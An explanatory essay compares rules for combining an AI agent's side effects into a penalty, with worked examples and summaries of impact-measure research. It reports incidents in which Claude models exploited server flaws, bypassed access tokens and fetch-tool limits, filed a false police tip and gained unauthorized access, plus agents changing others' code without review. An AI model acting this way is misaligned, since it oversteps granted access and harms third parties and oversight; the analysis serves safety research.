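# Sum, maximum or threshold: how to combine an AI agent's many small side effects

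## What is combined, and the four rules

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an AI agent causes that is not part of its task. An agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, such as a robot that tidies an office or a language model that operates a web browser. Some side effects are harmless or welcome, but the research is mostly about unwanted ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward does not depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list in advance everything else a robot might break.

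One way to limit an AI agent's side effects is to subtract a penalty for side effects of any kind from its reward. Because an agent may cause many effects of different sizes, the designer needs an aggregation rule, which is a function that turns the list of effects into a single number. The designer can add the effects up, take the worst one, count those above a set size, or use a curved penalty that falls between the first two. The choice matters most when an agent can do either a great many trivial harms or one serious harm, because different rules then give the larger penalty to different options.

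### A case from October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unwanted action by Claude models on other people's systems. The models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around the tokens and fees that restricted access to some data, and used URL shorteners to get past limits in their own page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, which is often plausible for single cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), one model sent a false tip about a murder to a police website, but the tip went to the site's spam and never reached the police.

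Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not disclose how many such incidents there were or in what share of test runs they occurred. The number could be large, because Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, as Park (2026) explains in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of the disclosure. If a model misbehaved in one run out of a hundred, a thousand runs of a single task would have about ten small effects on somebody's server.

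A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or worse severity. Anthropic called the October behaviors significantly less severe than these incidents. That judgment compares kinds of behavior, so it leaves open how all the minor actions together compare with one serious break-in. Answering that would require the number of minor actions, a size for each, and a rule for combining them.

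### From effects to a penalty

The effect size x_i is a number, zero or more, that measures how large or how bad side effect i is. Reasonable people will choose different scales. The false murder tip has a size close to zero if it is judged by its consequences. The Philadelphia police would presumably put it higher, since they spoke of "real victims, grieving families" in a statement carried by Fortune.

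The size of a side effect is always relative to a baseline, the state of the world to which one compares the agent's result. Amodei and colleagues rejected the starting state as a very naive baseline, because an agent that is penalized for every difference from it will resist all change, including natural change and the actions of other people. A better baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had stayed passive, but passivity is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box, since stopping suddenly may mean dropping it. They therefore also suggested comparing the agent with a policy that is known to be safe, even if it is not very good at the task.

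The choice of what to measure matters as much. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a spinning fan, which can count as unchanging or as constantly changing, depending on how the designer represents the room. Later proposals measure lost or gained abilities instead of physical differences. The best known are attainable utility preservation and relative reachability.

With sizes and a baseline in place, the agent's objective takes this general form:

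task reward − λ × aggregate(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how much reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of aggregated side effect. At λ = 0, the agent ignores side effects. If λ is too high, the agent does nothing useful. The entry *Low impact* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this danger as setting the "loudness" of the penalty wrongly.

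### What the list can contain

The n items in the formula can be variables, meaning separate features of the world such as the position of a vase or a record in a database. They can also be victims, time steps, agents or possible outcomes. The same numbers may need to be combined differently depending on which of these the items are. A thousand effects of size 0.01 might be a thousand scratches on one person's car, one scratch on each of a thousand cars, or one scratch a day for almost three years.

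The simplest way to combine effects on variables is to count how many variables the agent affects. Arbital explains why this fails. Every act slightly influences everything in its future, if only through gravity, so an agent with an accurate model of physics would find that all its actions affect the same enormous number of variables. Every action would then get the same penalty, and the penalty would change no decision. Adding up how far things move, compared with doing nothing, avoids this problem because twitching a thumb barely moves distant atoms. But it has problems with chaotic systems such as the weather, where a small push eventually becomes a large one.

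The usual ways to combine an action's possible outcomes are to take the average or the worst case. Suppose a false tip has a 1% chance of sending detectives after an innocent person, an effect of size 5, and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is 0.05 and the worst is 5. Anthropic's phrase "minimal real-world impact" describes the effect that actually occurred, which is a different measure from the average or the worst case.

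Aggregating impact over agents raises a separate problem, which Arbital credits to Stuart Armstrong. Two AI systems share a task, and each will take over the whole task if the other stops. Each compares its own work with doing nothing, finds that the other would have produced almost the same result, and scores its own impact at nearly zero, even though their joint impact may be huge. No aggregation rule can fix this, since the sum and the maximum of two near-zero scores are also near zero. The designer has to compare the outcome when both systems work with the outcome when neither does, and only then assign a size to their impact.

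One system can use a different rule at each level. The alignment researcher Alex Turner did so in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the post that introduced attainable utility preservation. His list consists of goals, and the effect size is the change in how well the agent could pursue each goal after an action. The penalty is a weighted sum over the goals and an average over what the agent might observe. For each action, it takes the larger of an immediate and a long-term penalty, so that an effect which fades before the end of the plan is still penalized. It then adds up these figures over all the actions in the plan. Turner noticed that when only the larger penalty is taken, some impact in the smaller one goes uncounted. He answered that halving the agent's allowance fixes this, which is correct because two numbers never add up to more than twice the larger.

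When a designer mixes rules, their order matters too. For example, one plan might do two harms of size 3 to one person, and another might do one harm of size 4 to each of two people. If the designer adds up each person's harms and then takes the largest total, the plans score 6 and 4, so the second is better. If the designer takes each person's worst harm and then adds these across people, the plans score 3 and 8, so the first is better.

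### Four rules, three plans

The sum rule sets the penalty to the weighted total of the effect sizes. An average ranks plans the same way as the sum, as long as every plan is averaged over the same list of effects, including those of size zero. The maximum rule sets the penalty to the size of the largest effect. A threshold count is the number of effects larger than a set size.

A curved penalty passes each effect size through a nonlinear function before adding. If the function is convex, as squaring is, a large effect counts for more than its share; if it is concave, as a square root is, a large effect counts for less. One family of curved penalties is useful for comparing the rules, because it runs from the sum to the maximum. The root-sum-power rule raises each size to a power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root:

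(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the plain sum. As p grows, the largest effect dominates and the result approaches the maximum. The outer root never changes which of two plans ranks higher, but it keeps the penalty in the same units as the effects, which matters when the penalty is weighed against reward.

Now take three plans that complete the same task equally well. Plan A has 1,000 side effects of size 0.01. Plan B has one, of size 5. Plan C has one of size 5 and another 999 of size 4.9. With equal weights, the penalties are:

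| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 5 | 4,900.1 |
| Maximum | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| Count of effects above 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Root of the summed squares (p = 2) | 0.32 | 5 | 155 |

Only the sum makes plan A worse than plan B, and a small departure from it reverses the ranking. For n equal effects of size x, the root-sum-power rule gives n^(1/p) × x. Plan A therefore scores 10 at p = 1 (the plain sum), about 3.2 at p = 1.2 and exactly 1 at p = 1.5, while plan B, with its single effect, scores 5 throughout. The two are equal when 1,000^(1/p) = 500, so p = ln 1,000 / ln 500, or about 1.11. A designer who sets p slightly above this may change the agent's choice without intending to.

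How easily the ranking reverses depends on the numbers. With a million effects of size 0.01 instead of a thousand, the crossing point rises to about 2.2, and plan A is worse even under the root of the summed squares, by 10 to 5. A convex curve discounts small harms, but enough of them can overcome the discount, whereas under the maximum rule no number of them can outweigh a single larger harm.

Plan C is plan B with 999 further harms, each nearly as bad as the first, yet the maximum rule gives both plans a penalty of 5. Once an agent under this rule has accepted one effect of size 5, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid the others. The threshold count does separate B from C, but it ignores how far an effect exceeds the threshold, so a single effect of size 500 would count as one, just like plan B's effect of size 5. The count also depends on where the designer sets the threshold. With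 the threshold at 0.005 instead of 0.1, plan A scores 1,000 and plan B still scores 1.

Counting is still convenient because it doesn't require knowing the exact size of each side effect. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) label each of an office-assistant model's tools by what it does to the world. A tool is "destructive" if nobody can undo its effect, so sending an email and deleting a calendar event are in the same class. On one set of test tasks, their checker found 94 destructive actions that an untrained base model took without the user's confirmation. Each counted once, regardless of what the email said or how important the event was.

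The penalty weight λ can also determine which plan the agent chooses. In a slightly changed version of the example, plan A earns a reward of 12, plan B earns 10, and the agent can do nothing for a reward of zero. Under the sum rule, the agent chooses A when λ is below 0.4, chooses B when λ is between 0.4 and 2, and does nothing when λ is above 2. Under the maximum rule, it chooses A at every weight up to 1,200. A designer who switches rules but keeps the old weight will get a very different agent, and may wrongly attribute the whole difference to the rule.

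### Why some designers accept small harms

Much of the work on side effects began with the fear of catastrophe, which makes plan A look fairly attractive. Arbital defines a low-impact agent as one that tries to avoid disastrous side effects by avoiding large ones in general. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner hoped that with a safe impact measure we may get "arbitrarily-intelligent unaligned agents which do small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things." Turner meant that a penalty could limit the damage from an unaligned agent, one whose goals differ from what people want, even if the agent's designers never managed to get those goals right.

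There is a good argument for this. In Turner's example, making one needless paperclip leaves nearly all other possibilities open, whereas turning a planet into paperclips would take a long time to undo, and the energy used could never be recovered. People who survive a small harm can also correct the agent that caused it. And since every action has some small effect, an agent penalized heavily for each one may be too cautious to be worth building.

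Small harms can still matter as evidence about the agent, which no total of damage captures. Anthropic attributed most of its October cases to "persistence", the habit of working around a restriction when the task cannot be completed as given. Rijo reported that the company switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring catches such behavior. That is a strong response to minimal damage, but it makes sense if the same habit could do more harm elsewhere.

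Turner's remark also doesn't settle which rule to use, because "small" might describe each harm or all of them together. If only the worst harm has to be small, an agent can do any number of minor ones, and may even gain by splitting a large harm into pieces. Turner's own penalty is stricter because it adds up the changes from all the agent's actions, so a thousand small changes count against the same allowance as one large change.

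## Adding the effects up

Most penalties on side effects are sums. One advantage of the sum rule is that each further harm raises the penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase still has a reason to spare the next. It may have no such reason under the maximum rule, as plan C showed.

With a sum, each unit of damage also reduces the agent's reward by the same amount, λ, whether it is the first unit or the thousandth. A designer can therefore judge each action separately. If one program steers a robot's arm and another its wheels, each can weigh its own damage against its own gains without knowing the other's total. The agent also gains nothing by splitting one harm into several smaller ones of the same total size. Canada's air quality health index similarly adds up the risks from several pollutants.

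Sums also suit reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's score is already the sum of its rewards from every step, so a designer can subtract each step's penalty from that step's reward without changing the training algorithm.

### Two measures that add

Some early methods penalized an agent for making it impossible to return to a reference state, such as the one it started in. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pointed out that such a penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

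Their replacement, relative reachability, covers every possible state. For each state y, it compares how easily the agent can reach y from the current state s with how easily it could reach y from the baseline state s′. It then averages the losses over all N states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The reachability R is 0 for a state the agent can never reach and 1 for the state it is already in. In the discounted version, R falls as the number of steps needed to reach the state increases. Taking the maximum with zero drops any gains, so opening a door does not offset breaking a vase. The agent's reward is reduced by λ times this average at every time step.

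The baseline determines how often the agent is penalized for the same loss. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent is penalized at every step while the difference lasts. A loss of 0.1 at step 5 of a 20-step task then leads to 16 penalties, or 1.6 in total. Krakovna and colleagues preferred a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized 0.1 only once.

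They tested the measure in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner for good, while a slightly longer one pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. With relative reachability, the agent took the safe path under every baseline. With the older penalty, it always took the unsafe one, because moving the box in either direction already incurred the maximum penalty.

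However, adding over states is different from adding over vases. Suppose a room holds many vases, and the agent can break any of them but repair none. Breaking one cuts off every state in which that vase is intact, which is half of all states. Breaking a second cuts off half of the rest. If reachability is not discounted, the penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, so the penalty for a hundred vases is just under twice the penalty for one. Although the formula is a plain average over states, each vase adds only half as much penalty as the one before, and after the tenth the agent has almost no reason to spare the others. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others. The right weights would make each vase add the same penalty, for example by putting all the weight on states with exactly one intact vase, but few designers would think of them.

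Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner introduced in his 2018 post, uses goals in place of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions unrelated to its task. The penalty for action a in state s adds up the changes in how well the agent could pursue each goal, compared with doing nothing (∅):

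penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ is the reward for goal i that the agent could expect if it took that action now and pursued only goal i afterwards. The absolute value deliberately penalizes the agent for gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by the total value that the agent could attain across all the goals after doing nothing, and multiplied the result by λ. Later versions divide by the number of goals, which makes the penalty an average.

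AUP uses the stepwise baseline, so it penalizes each action once. A harm still counts for less the later it happens, because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards and penalties. At the discount factor of 0.996 per step that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty for a harm at step 1,000 is weighted at less than 2% of what it would be at the start.

In 2019, an AUP agent that planned with a perfect model of its surroundings avoided the side effect in all five gridworlds tested. The side effects included pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling an off switch. An ordinary agent failed in three of the gridworlds. Relative reachability failed in two, but Turner and colleagues traced this to the baseline it used and to the fact that it ignored gains. Both measures average over a list, so the comparison is no evidence for or against adding effects up.

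*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more principled argument for adding. In its setup, the designer will reveal the agent's true goal at some unknown later time, and until then the agent has only a probability for each possible goal. The agent does best by maximizing a weighted sum of the reward it expects now and its average future ability to pursue the possible goals, with each goal weighted by its probability. Future ability gets more weight when the designer is more likely to reveal the goal at any given step.

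This is a good reason to add over goals when only one of them will turn out to be the true one. It doesn't follow that we should add up harms that all happen together. The argument also doesn't lead exactly to AUP, because the formula it leads to has no absolute values. On 1,000 randomly drawn goals, the AUP agent scored better than an agent without a penalty 78% of the time in one gridworld but only 49% of the time in another.

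### Long lists and weights

An average over a long list can hide a large loss. Suppose a shortcut gains the agent 0.1 units of reward but destroys its ability to pursue one auxiliary goal, a loss of 1. With ten goals on the list, the average loss is 0.1, and at λ = 2 the penalty of 0.2 outweighs the gain. The designer then adds 990 goals that the shortcut does not affect. The average loss drops to 0.001 and the penalty to 0.002, so the agent takes the shortcut. To restore the old penalty, the designer has to raise λ to 200. A plain sum avoids this, but if every action slightly affects the new goals, the penalty for every action increases.

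Finding a good λ is hard even when the list is fixed. In the AUP gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode and so removed the agent's ability to pursue anything else, which made the penalty larger than the reward. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) warns that the useful range can be very small. A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in fixed steps may go from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe in a single step.

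The weights on individual items can matter even more. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed describing the world with millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of these variables. The simplest penalty on such a list is a weighted distance, which multiplies each variable's deviation from the baseline by a weight and adds the results. But Armstrong and Levinstein were not committed to adding, and one of their formulas takes the largest difference in probability instead.

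Armstrong has used the temperature of Venus to show that changing the weights can reverse the verdict, even when the list of variables and the rule for combining them stay the same. Suppose an AI is working on a cure for cancer, and its actions warm the surface of Venus by one degree. If the penalty is meant to protect what people care about, the temperature of Venus should have a tiny weight, and the cure is easily worth the change. If the penalty is meant to keep the AI from becoming powerful, the weight should be enormous, because only an immensely powerful system could warm a planet, and the warming would mean that the attempt to contain the AI had failed.

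Giving every side effect the same weight is also a choice, and often a bad one. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of its waste. It will prefer a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a lot of oxygen. Changing λ does not help, because a value high enough to prevent the toxic waste would also shut the plant down. Taking the maximum wouldn't help either, since oxygen would still be the largest item by mass. The designer has to weight each substance by the harm it does.

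### What an ordinary reward can express

Sums fit reinforcement learning well for a mathematical reason. An ordinary reward function assigns one number to each action in each state, regardless of what happened earlier. Suppose a designer has several such functions, one for each kind of harm or benefit, and wants to rank policies (rules for choosing actions) by some combination of their expected total rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that one ordinary reward function can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards can.

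For example, a robot might have a choice between a left route, which does 4 units of damage to the carpet, and a right route, which does 4 units to the wall. If it tosses a coin to choose, the expected damage is 2 units to each.

| Policy | Carpet | Wall | Larger of the two | Number above 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Right | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

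Under the maximum rule and the threshold count, the coin toss is better than either route. But an ordinary reward always gives the coin toss the average of the two routes' scores, so it cannot rank the toss above both. An ordinary reward can match the sum, which ranks all three policies equal.

The general proof uses the same fact. Each policy has a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected total of any ordinary reward is a weighted sum of the entries in this list. If the designer's ranking depends only on the totals of the separate rewards, two lists with the same totals must get the same score. Linear algebra then shows that the score must be a weighted sum of those totals. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes ranking policies by their worst total (maximin) or by how many thresholds they meet. It also excludes maximizing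 one reward subject to a minimum for another, and putting the rewards in a strict order of priority.

Skalse and Abate compare their result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about a group that has a utility function, as does each of its members. Harsanyi showed that if the group is indifferent between two lotteries over outcomes whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, rewards replace members and the agent's possible histories replace outcomes. It needed its own proof because there can be infinitely many histories, and because an agent's policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

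Harsanyi's theorem is a serious argument for adding up people's welfare, but it assumes that the group itself maximizes an expected utility. Anyone who thinks that tossing a coin between two victims is fairer than picking one of them will reject that premise. An ordinary reinforcement learner satisfies it by design, so the newer theorem describes a method of training and gives no reason to think that harms really add up.

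It also leaves designers more freedom than it first appears to, because it concerns the ranking of all policies. If the designer only wants one particular policy to come out best, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, an ordinary reward of zero for that action and −1 for any other is enough. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. I think they are right as a matter of engineering.

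The theorem also covers only expected totals. Every coin toss ends with 4 units of damage to something, so a designer who fears the worst actual damage has no reason to prefer the toss. Within a single step, a reward can still subtract the largest of ten harms the agent does, or the sum of their squares, because these depend only on the current state and action. But at the usual discount rates, a second theorem in the same paper rules out penalties that depend on the largest total over a whole run, or on a curve applied to that total.

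To keep the worst total low, an agent needs to remember the damage it has already done. Suppose the robot has done 3 units of damage to the carpet and none to the wall. It should now risk the wall, but if the numbers were reversed, it should risk the carpet. An ordinary reward can treat these cases differently only if the state includes a record of past damage. With such a record, the designer can penalize the agent at each step for any rise in the worst total so far. Without discounting, the penalties add up to exactly the final maximum. Skalse and Abate mention one tool of this kind, the reward machine, which attaches a simple automaton to the reward function. They also sketch how to train an agent directly on any smooth combination of expected totals, including a softened form of maximin. Other rules are therefore possible, but they take more work than a sum.

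### Offsets, double counting and noise

Under the sum rule, any harm can be traded against others, so an agent may accept one large harm to avoid many small ones. That is why it prefers plan B to plan A. Armstrong gives a more alarming case, in which an AI takes control of everyone's brains. The AI is penalized for changing a few variables, such as the metal in people's heads, but it can then direct human behavior so that everything else stays close to the baseline.

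Defenders of the sum can reply that the sizes were wrong, and that if mind control is worse than all the other deviations together, the designer should give it a larger weight. That works if the designer has thought of the harm in advance and knows roughly how many small harms might stand against it. At size 50, plan B's harm outweighs a thousand harms of size 0.01, but not ten thousand. Relative reachability and AUP give no credit for improvements, so an agent cannot make up for burning down a house by planting trees, but it can still burn down the house to avoid enough scratches elsewhere.

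Double counting is a milder problem. If a list contains the carpet's color, dampness and resale value, an agent that floods the room is penalized three times for damaging the carpet. The total then depends on how finely the designer described each part of the world. Overlapping items can share one weight if the designer knows which ones overlap.

In AUP, the overlap is useful. Turner and colleagues found in 2019 that five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. If the abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, they would have expected to need an enormous number. A few goals can therefore stand in for many harms that nobody listed. Harms that interfere with many goals also count for more, which is often right. A power cut matters more than a broken lamp because many activities need electricity.

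Noise is harder to deal with. Suppose the list has a million variables, and each differs from the baseline by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. The absolute differences add up to about 8,000, and chance alone moves this total by about 6 from one action to the next, enough to hide a real harm of size 5. The 8,000 doesn't affect the choice between two actions, because both incur it, but doing nothing scores zero by definition, so the agent has a strong reason to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem in chaotic environments, where every ordinary action leads to a very different world. Lowering λ enough to make the agent act also lets real harms through.

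The best remedy is to compare the outcomes one could have expected beforehand. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They would still call the AI's impact low, because many minor events could have swung such an election. A penalty can reflect this by averaging over chance before measuring the difference, so that random differences largely cancel. Lindner and colleagues recommended this approach in 2021, when they knew of no penalty that used it. Coarser variables also help, unless the noise is large enough to show up in them, as it is with the weather.

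### A harm penalty for language-model agents

Gridworlds are very different from the systems people now use. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested an additive penalty on agents built from large language models. Two agents worked on separate programming tasks in a shared codebase. One needed a change to a file that the other owned, and the reviewer who normally approved such changes had stopped responding. The owner could make the change anyway, which the study calls a favor. In the tasks that tested the penalty, the obvious change broke an absent team's software, but a safe alternative always existed.

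Without a penalty, agents running GPT-6 Luna did favors in 77.5% of tasks, and 43.9% of those favors were harmful. Choudhury and colleagues then told the agents that both of them would lose 10 points for each failed test of an absent team's software, the same amount an agent earned for each test its own work passed. The harmful share of favors fell to 24.1%. The share of tasks in which agents did favors also fell, by 7 percentage points to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents that needed help dropped by the same amount.

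The study also tried feedback without a penalty. Some agents saw reports of the tests that had failed after the previous task, and others also saw exactly which change had caused the failure. Converted into counts for the 200 tasks in each condition, the percentages give:

| Condition | Favors | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Harm penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
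| Test reports | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Test reports with the cause | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favors, and the number of safe ones rose by 20. In one task, the owner had raised a size limit for every team's software, but under the penalty it added a separate setting for the team that needed it. The penalty also prevented some harmless help. One owner had safely extended how long a single service kept its logs, but under the penalty it only endorsed the proposal and left the change to the absent reviewer.

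It is unclear how much of this the penalty caused. The penalized agents also learned after each task how many tests had failed, and feedback that named the cause prevented almost as many harmful favors while allowing far more safe ones. The owner earned no points for a favor in any condition, so an agent that cared only about its score had no reason to risk one. The 34 harmful favors that remained suggest that a penalty stated in a prompt influences a language model less than the formula reward − λ × penalty would imply.

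## Judging by the worst effect

The main attraction of the maximum rule is that an agent following it will never do a large harm to avoid smaller ones, however many there are. Some moral philosophers give similar priority to the worst off, and the US Air Quality Index reports the worst pollutant instead of a total.

The rule also requires less from the designer, who only has to place side effects on a common scale of severity, which can be as crude as "minor, moderate, severe". To add the effects up, the designer would have to decide, for example, how many broken vases are as bad as one deleted database. *Refinements of the maximin approach to decision-making in fuzzy environment* describes worst-case ranking as natural when the items are constraints that cannot compensate for one another. The advantage of needing only a crude scale shrinks once the designer subtracts the penalty from a reward,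 because "severe" then needs a number.

A designer who doesn't know the right weights for an agent's side effects can still limit their weighted average by limiting the largest effect. If every effect is at most 2, the average is at most 2 whatever the weights are. If all the weight falls on the largest effect, the average equals that effect, so minimizing the maximum is the same as minimizing the average under the least favorable weights. But limiting the largest effect doesn't limit the total, since a thousand effects of size 2 still add up to 2,000.

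The maximum is also less sensitive to noise. In the earlier example of a million slightly noisy variables, the largest random difference is only about 0.05, so a real harm of size 5 stands out.

Armstrong and Levinstein built one of their penalties this way. They divide possible worlds into cells, one for each combination of values of the chosen variables, and penalize the AI for the largest change it makes to the probability of any cell. An AI that steers the world into one particular state raises the probability of that state's cell to nearly 1 and gets almost the highest possible penalty. But if probability would have been spread evenly over a million cells and the AI shifts it all to a different million, the largest change is only one in a million, even though every likely outcome has been replaced. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work.

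### Three meanings of "worst case"

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by two routes. On the hall route, it always leaves three scuffs, each of size 2. On the stairs route, it usually does no damage, but one time in ten it breaks a window, an effect of size 7.

Two designers could both say that they judge by the worst case and still have the robot take different routes. One finds the worst effect within each outcome and averages these effects, weighted by probability. The hall scores 2 and the stairs 0.7, so the robot takes the stairs. The other adds up the effects within each outcome and uses the worst total. The hall scores 6 and the stairs 7, so the robot takes the hall.

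A robot may also know exactly what it will damage but not whether anyone minds. It can then look for the worst case over possible human preferences. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a penalty of this kind. It takes a large set of utility functions, meant to include everything people might care about, and finds the one whose expected value the AI changes most. A different approach is to minimize regret, the gap between what the robot achieves and what it could have achieved with a better choice.

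### Which side effects to ask about

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) used regret to decide what a robot should ask its user. The robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safe. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Three slower routes go through a door that the user may want shut, and on two of those the robot also moves a box that may contain something fragile. The robot knows what each route changes, but not which changes the user would accept. It sorts the features of the building into free, locked and unknown, and treats the unknown ones as locked until the user says otherwise.

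The robot first works out which unknown features matter. It plans the best route as if all of them were free to change and notes which ones that route changes. It then locks some of those features and plans again, repeating this until it finds no new ones. This leaves the carpet, the door and two boxes. The robot excludes a third box and another door because no good route would touch them.

The robot may then interrupt the user once, to ask about k of the remaining features. Let u(Q, C) be the value of the best permitted route after question Q, if C is the set of features that are really free. The robot can change only features that are in both Q and C. The maximum regret of a question is

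MR(Q) = max [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

where the maximum covers every set C and every other question Q′ of the same length. The robot asks the question for which this number is smallest.

Suppose the values are 10 for the carpet route, 8 for the door with the first box, 7 for the door with the second box, 4 for the door alone, and 0 for a long detour that changes nothing. The robot may ask about two features.

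| Question | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Only the door and first box are free | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Carpet and first box | Only the door and first box are free | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| Door and first box | Only the carpet is free | 10 − 0 = 10 |

The other pairs have a maximum regret of 8 or 10, so the robot asks about the carpet and the door. Comparing worst outcomes instead of worst regrets would not help it choose, because whatever it asks, the user might refuse everything and the robot would have to take the detour. The regret in that case is zero, because no other question would have done better.

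Here the robot minimizes lost reward, not damage. The locks keep it safe, since it never changes a feature without permission. Changing a feature is either allowed or forbidden, so there is no need to compare a dirty carpet with a broken vase.

Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 1,500 simulated six-by-six rooms, each with ten randomly placed carpets. The algorithm always found a question with the smallest possible maximum regret, and needed far less computation than checking every question. A greedy method, which builds up a question a few features at a time, did about as well on short questions but worse on longer ones. The difference was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten mattered. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions were good.

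The algorithm minimizes maximum regret, so it was bound to win on that measure. A more informative test, also run without real users, measured average regret when a simulated user had a fixed probability of allowing each change. The algorithm still beat the greedy method, except when the user was almost certain to refuse or to agree.

The method assumes that the robot already has a safe route, however slow. If the robot has none, it should ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists. The same researchers developed an algorithm for this in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*.

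### When further harm is free

Plan C showed the main defect of the maximum rule. After one effect of size 5, further effects up to that size add nothing to the penalty. If the first effect is unavoidable, the agent will cause the other 999 too if each saves it a second.

Penalties on irreversible acts have the same defect, because they are as high for one broken vase as for a hundred. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of making an omelette. The cook has to break eggs, which is irreversible, so setting the kitchen on fire afterwards adds nothing to the penalty.

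Their experiments confirm this. When the agent could finish its task without doing anything irreversible, the penalty worked and the agent went around a vase. In two puzzles, the agent had to collect coins that vanished when it took them, so it could not avoid irreversible acts. It pushed every box, two in one puzzle and three in the other, into places from which nobody could recover them, as did an agent with no penalty. An agent with a reward for keeping many future tasks possible, which is an average, ruined no boxes in the smaller puzzle. In the larger puzzle, which required a neural-network approximation of that reward, the agent ruined about one box per attempt.

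Decision theorists call this the drowning effect. *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2018) traces it to minimum and maximum operations, which let one extreme result blur every other difference between two plans. Such a rule can violate Pareto efficiency, the principle that a plan is better if it is at least as good in every respect and strictly better in one. The maximum rule ranks plans B and C equal, even though B is better in 999 respects and worse in none.

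### Comparing the second worst

The standard repair is leximax. It sorts each plan's effects from largest to smallest and compares the two lists from the top. If the worst effects are equal, it compares the second worst, then the third worst, and so on. The plan with the smaller effect at the first difference is better. (When the numbers measure benefits, the same idea is called leximin.)

Plans B and C both have a worst effect of 5, but B's second-worst effect is 0 and C's is 4.9, so leximax ranks B higher. It still ranks plan A above plan B, because A's worst effect is only 0.01, and it would do so even if A had a billion effects. As under the maximum rule, no number of smaller effects can outweigh the worst one.

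Suppose plan D has a single effect of size 5.01. Leximax prefers plan C, whose effects add up to 4,900.1, because its worst effect is smaller by 0.01. Few people would agree, and hardly anyone can measure harm that precisely.

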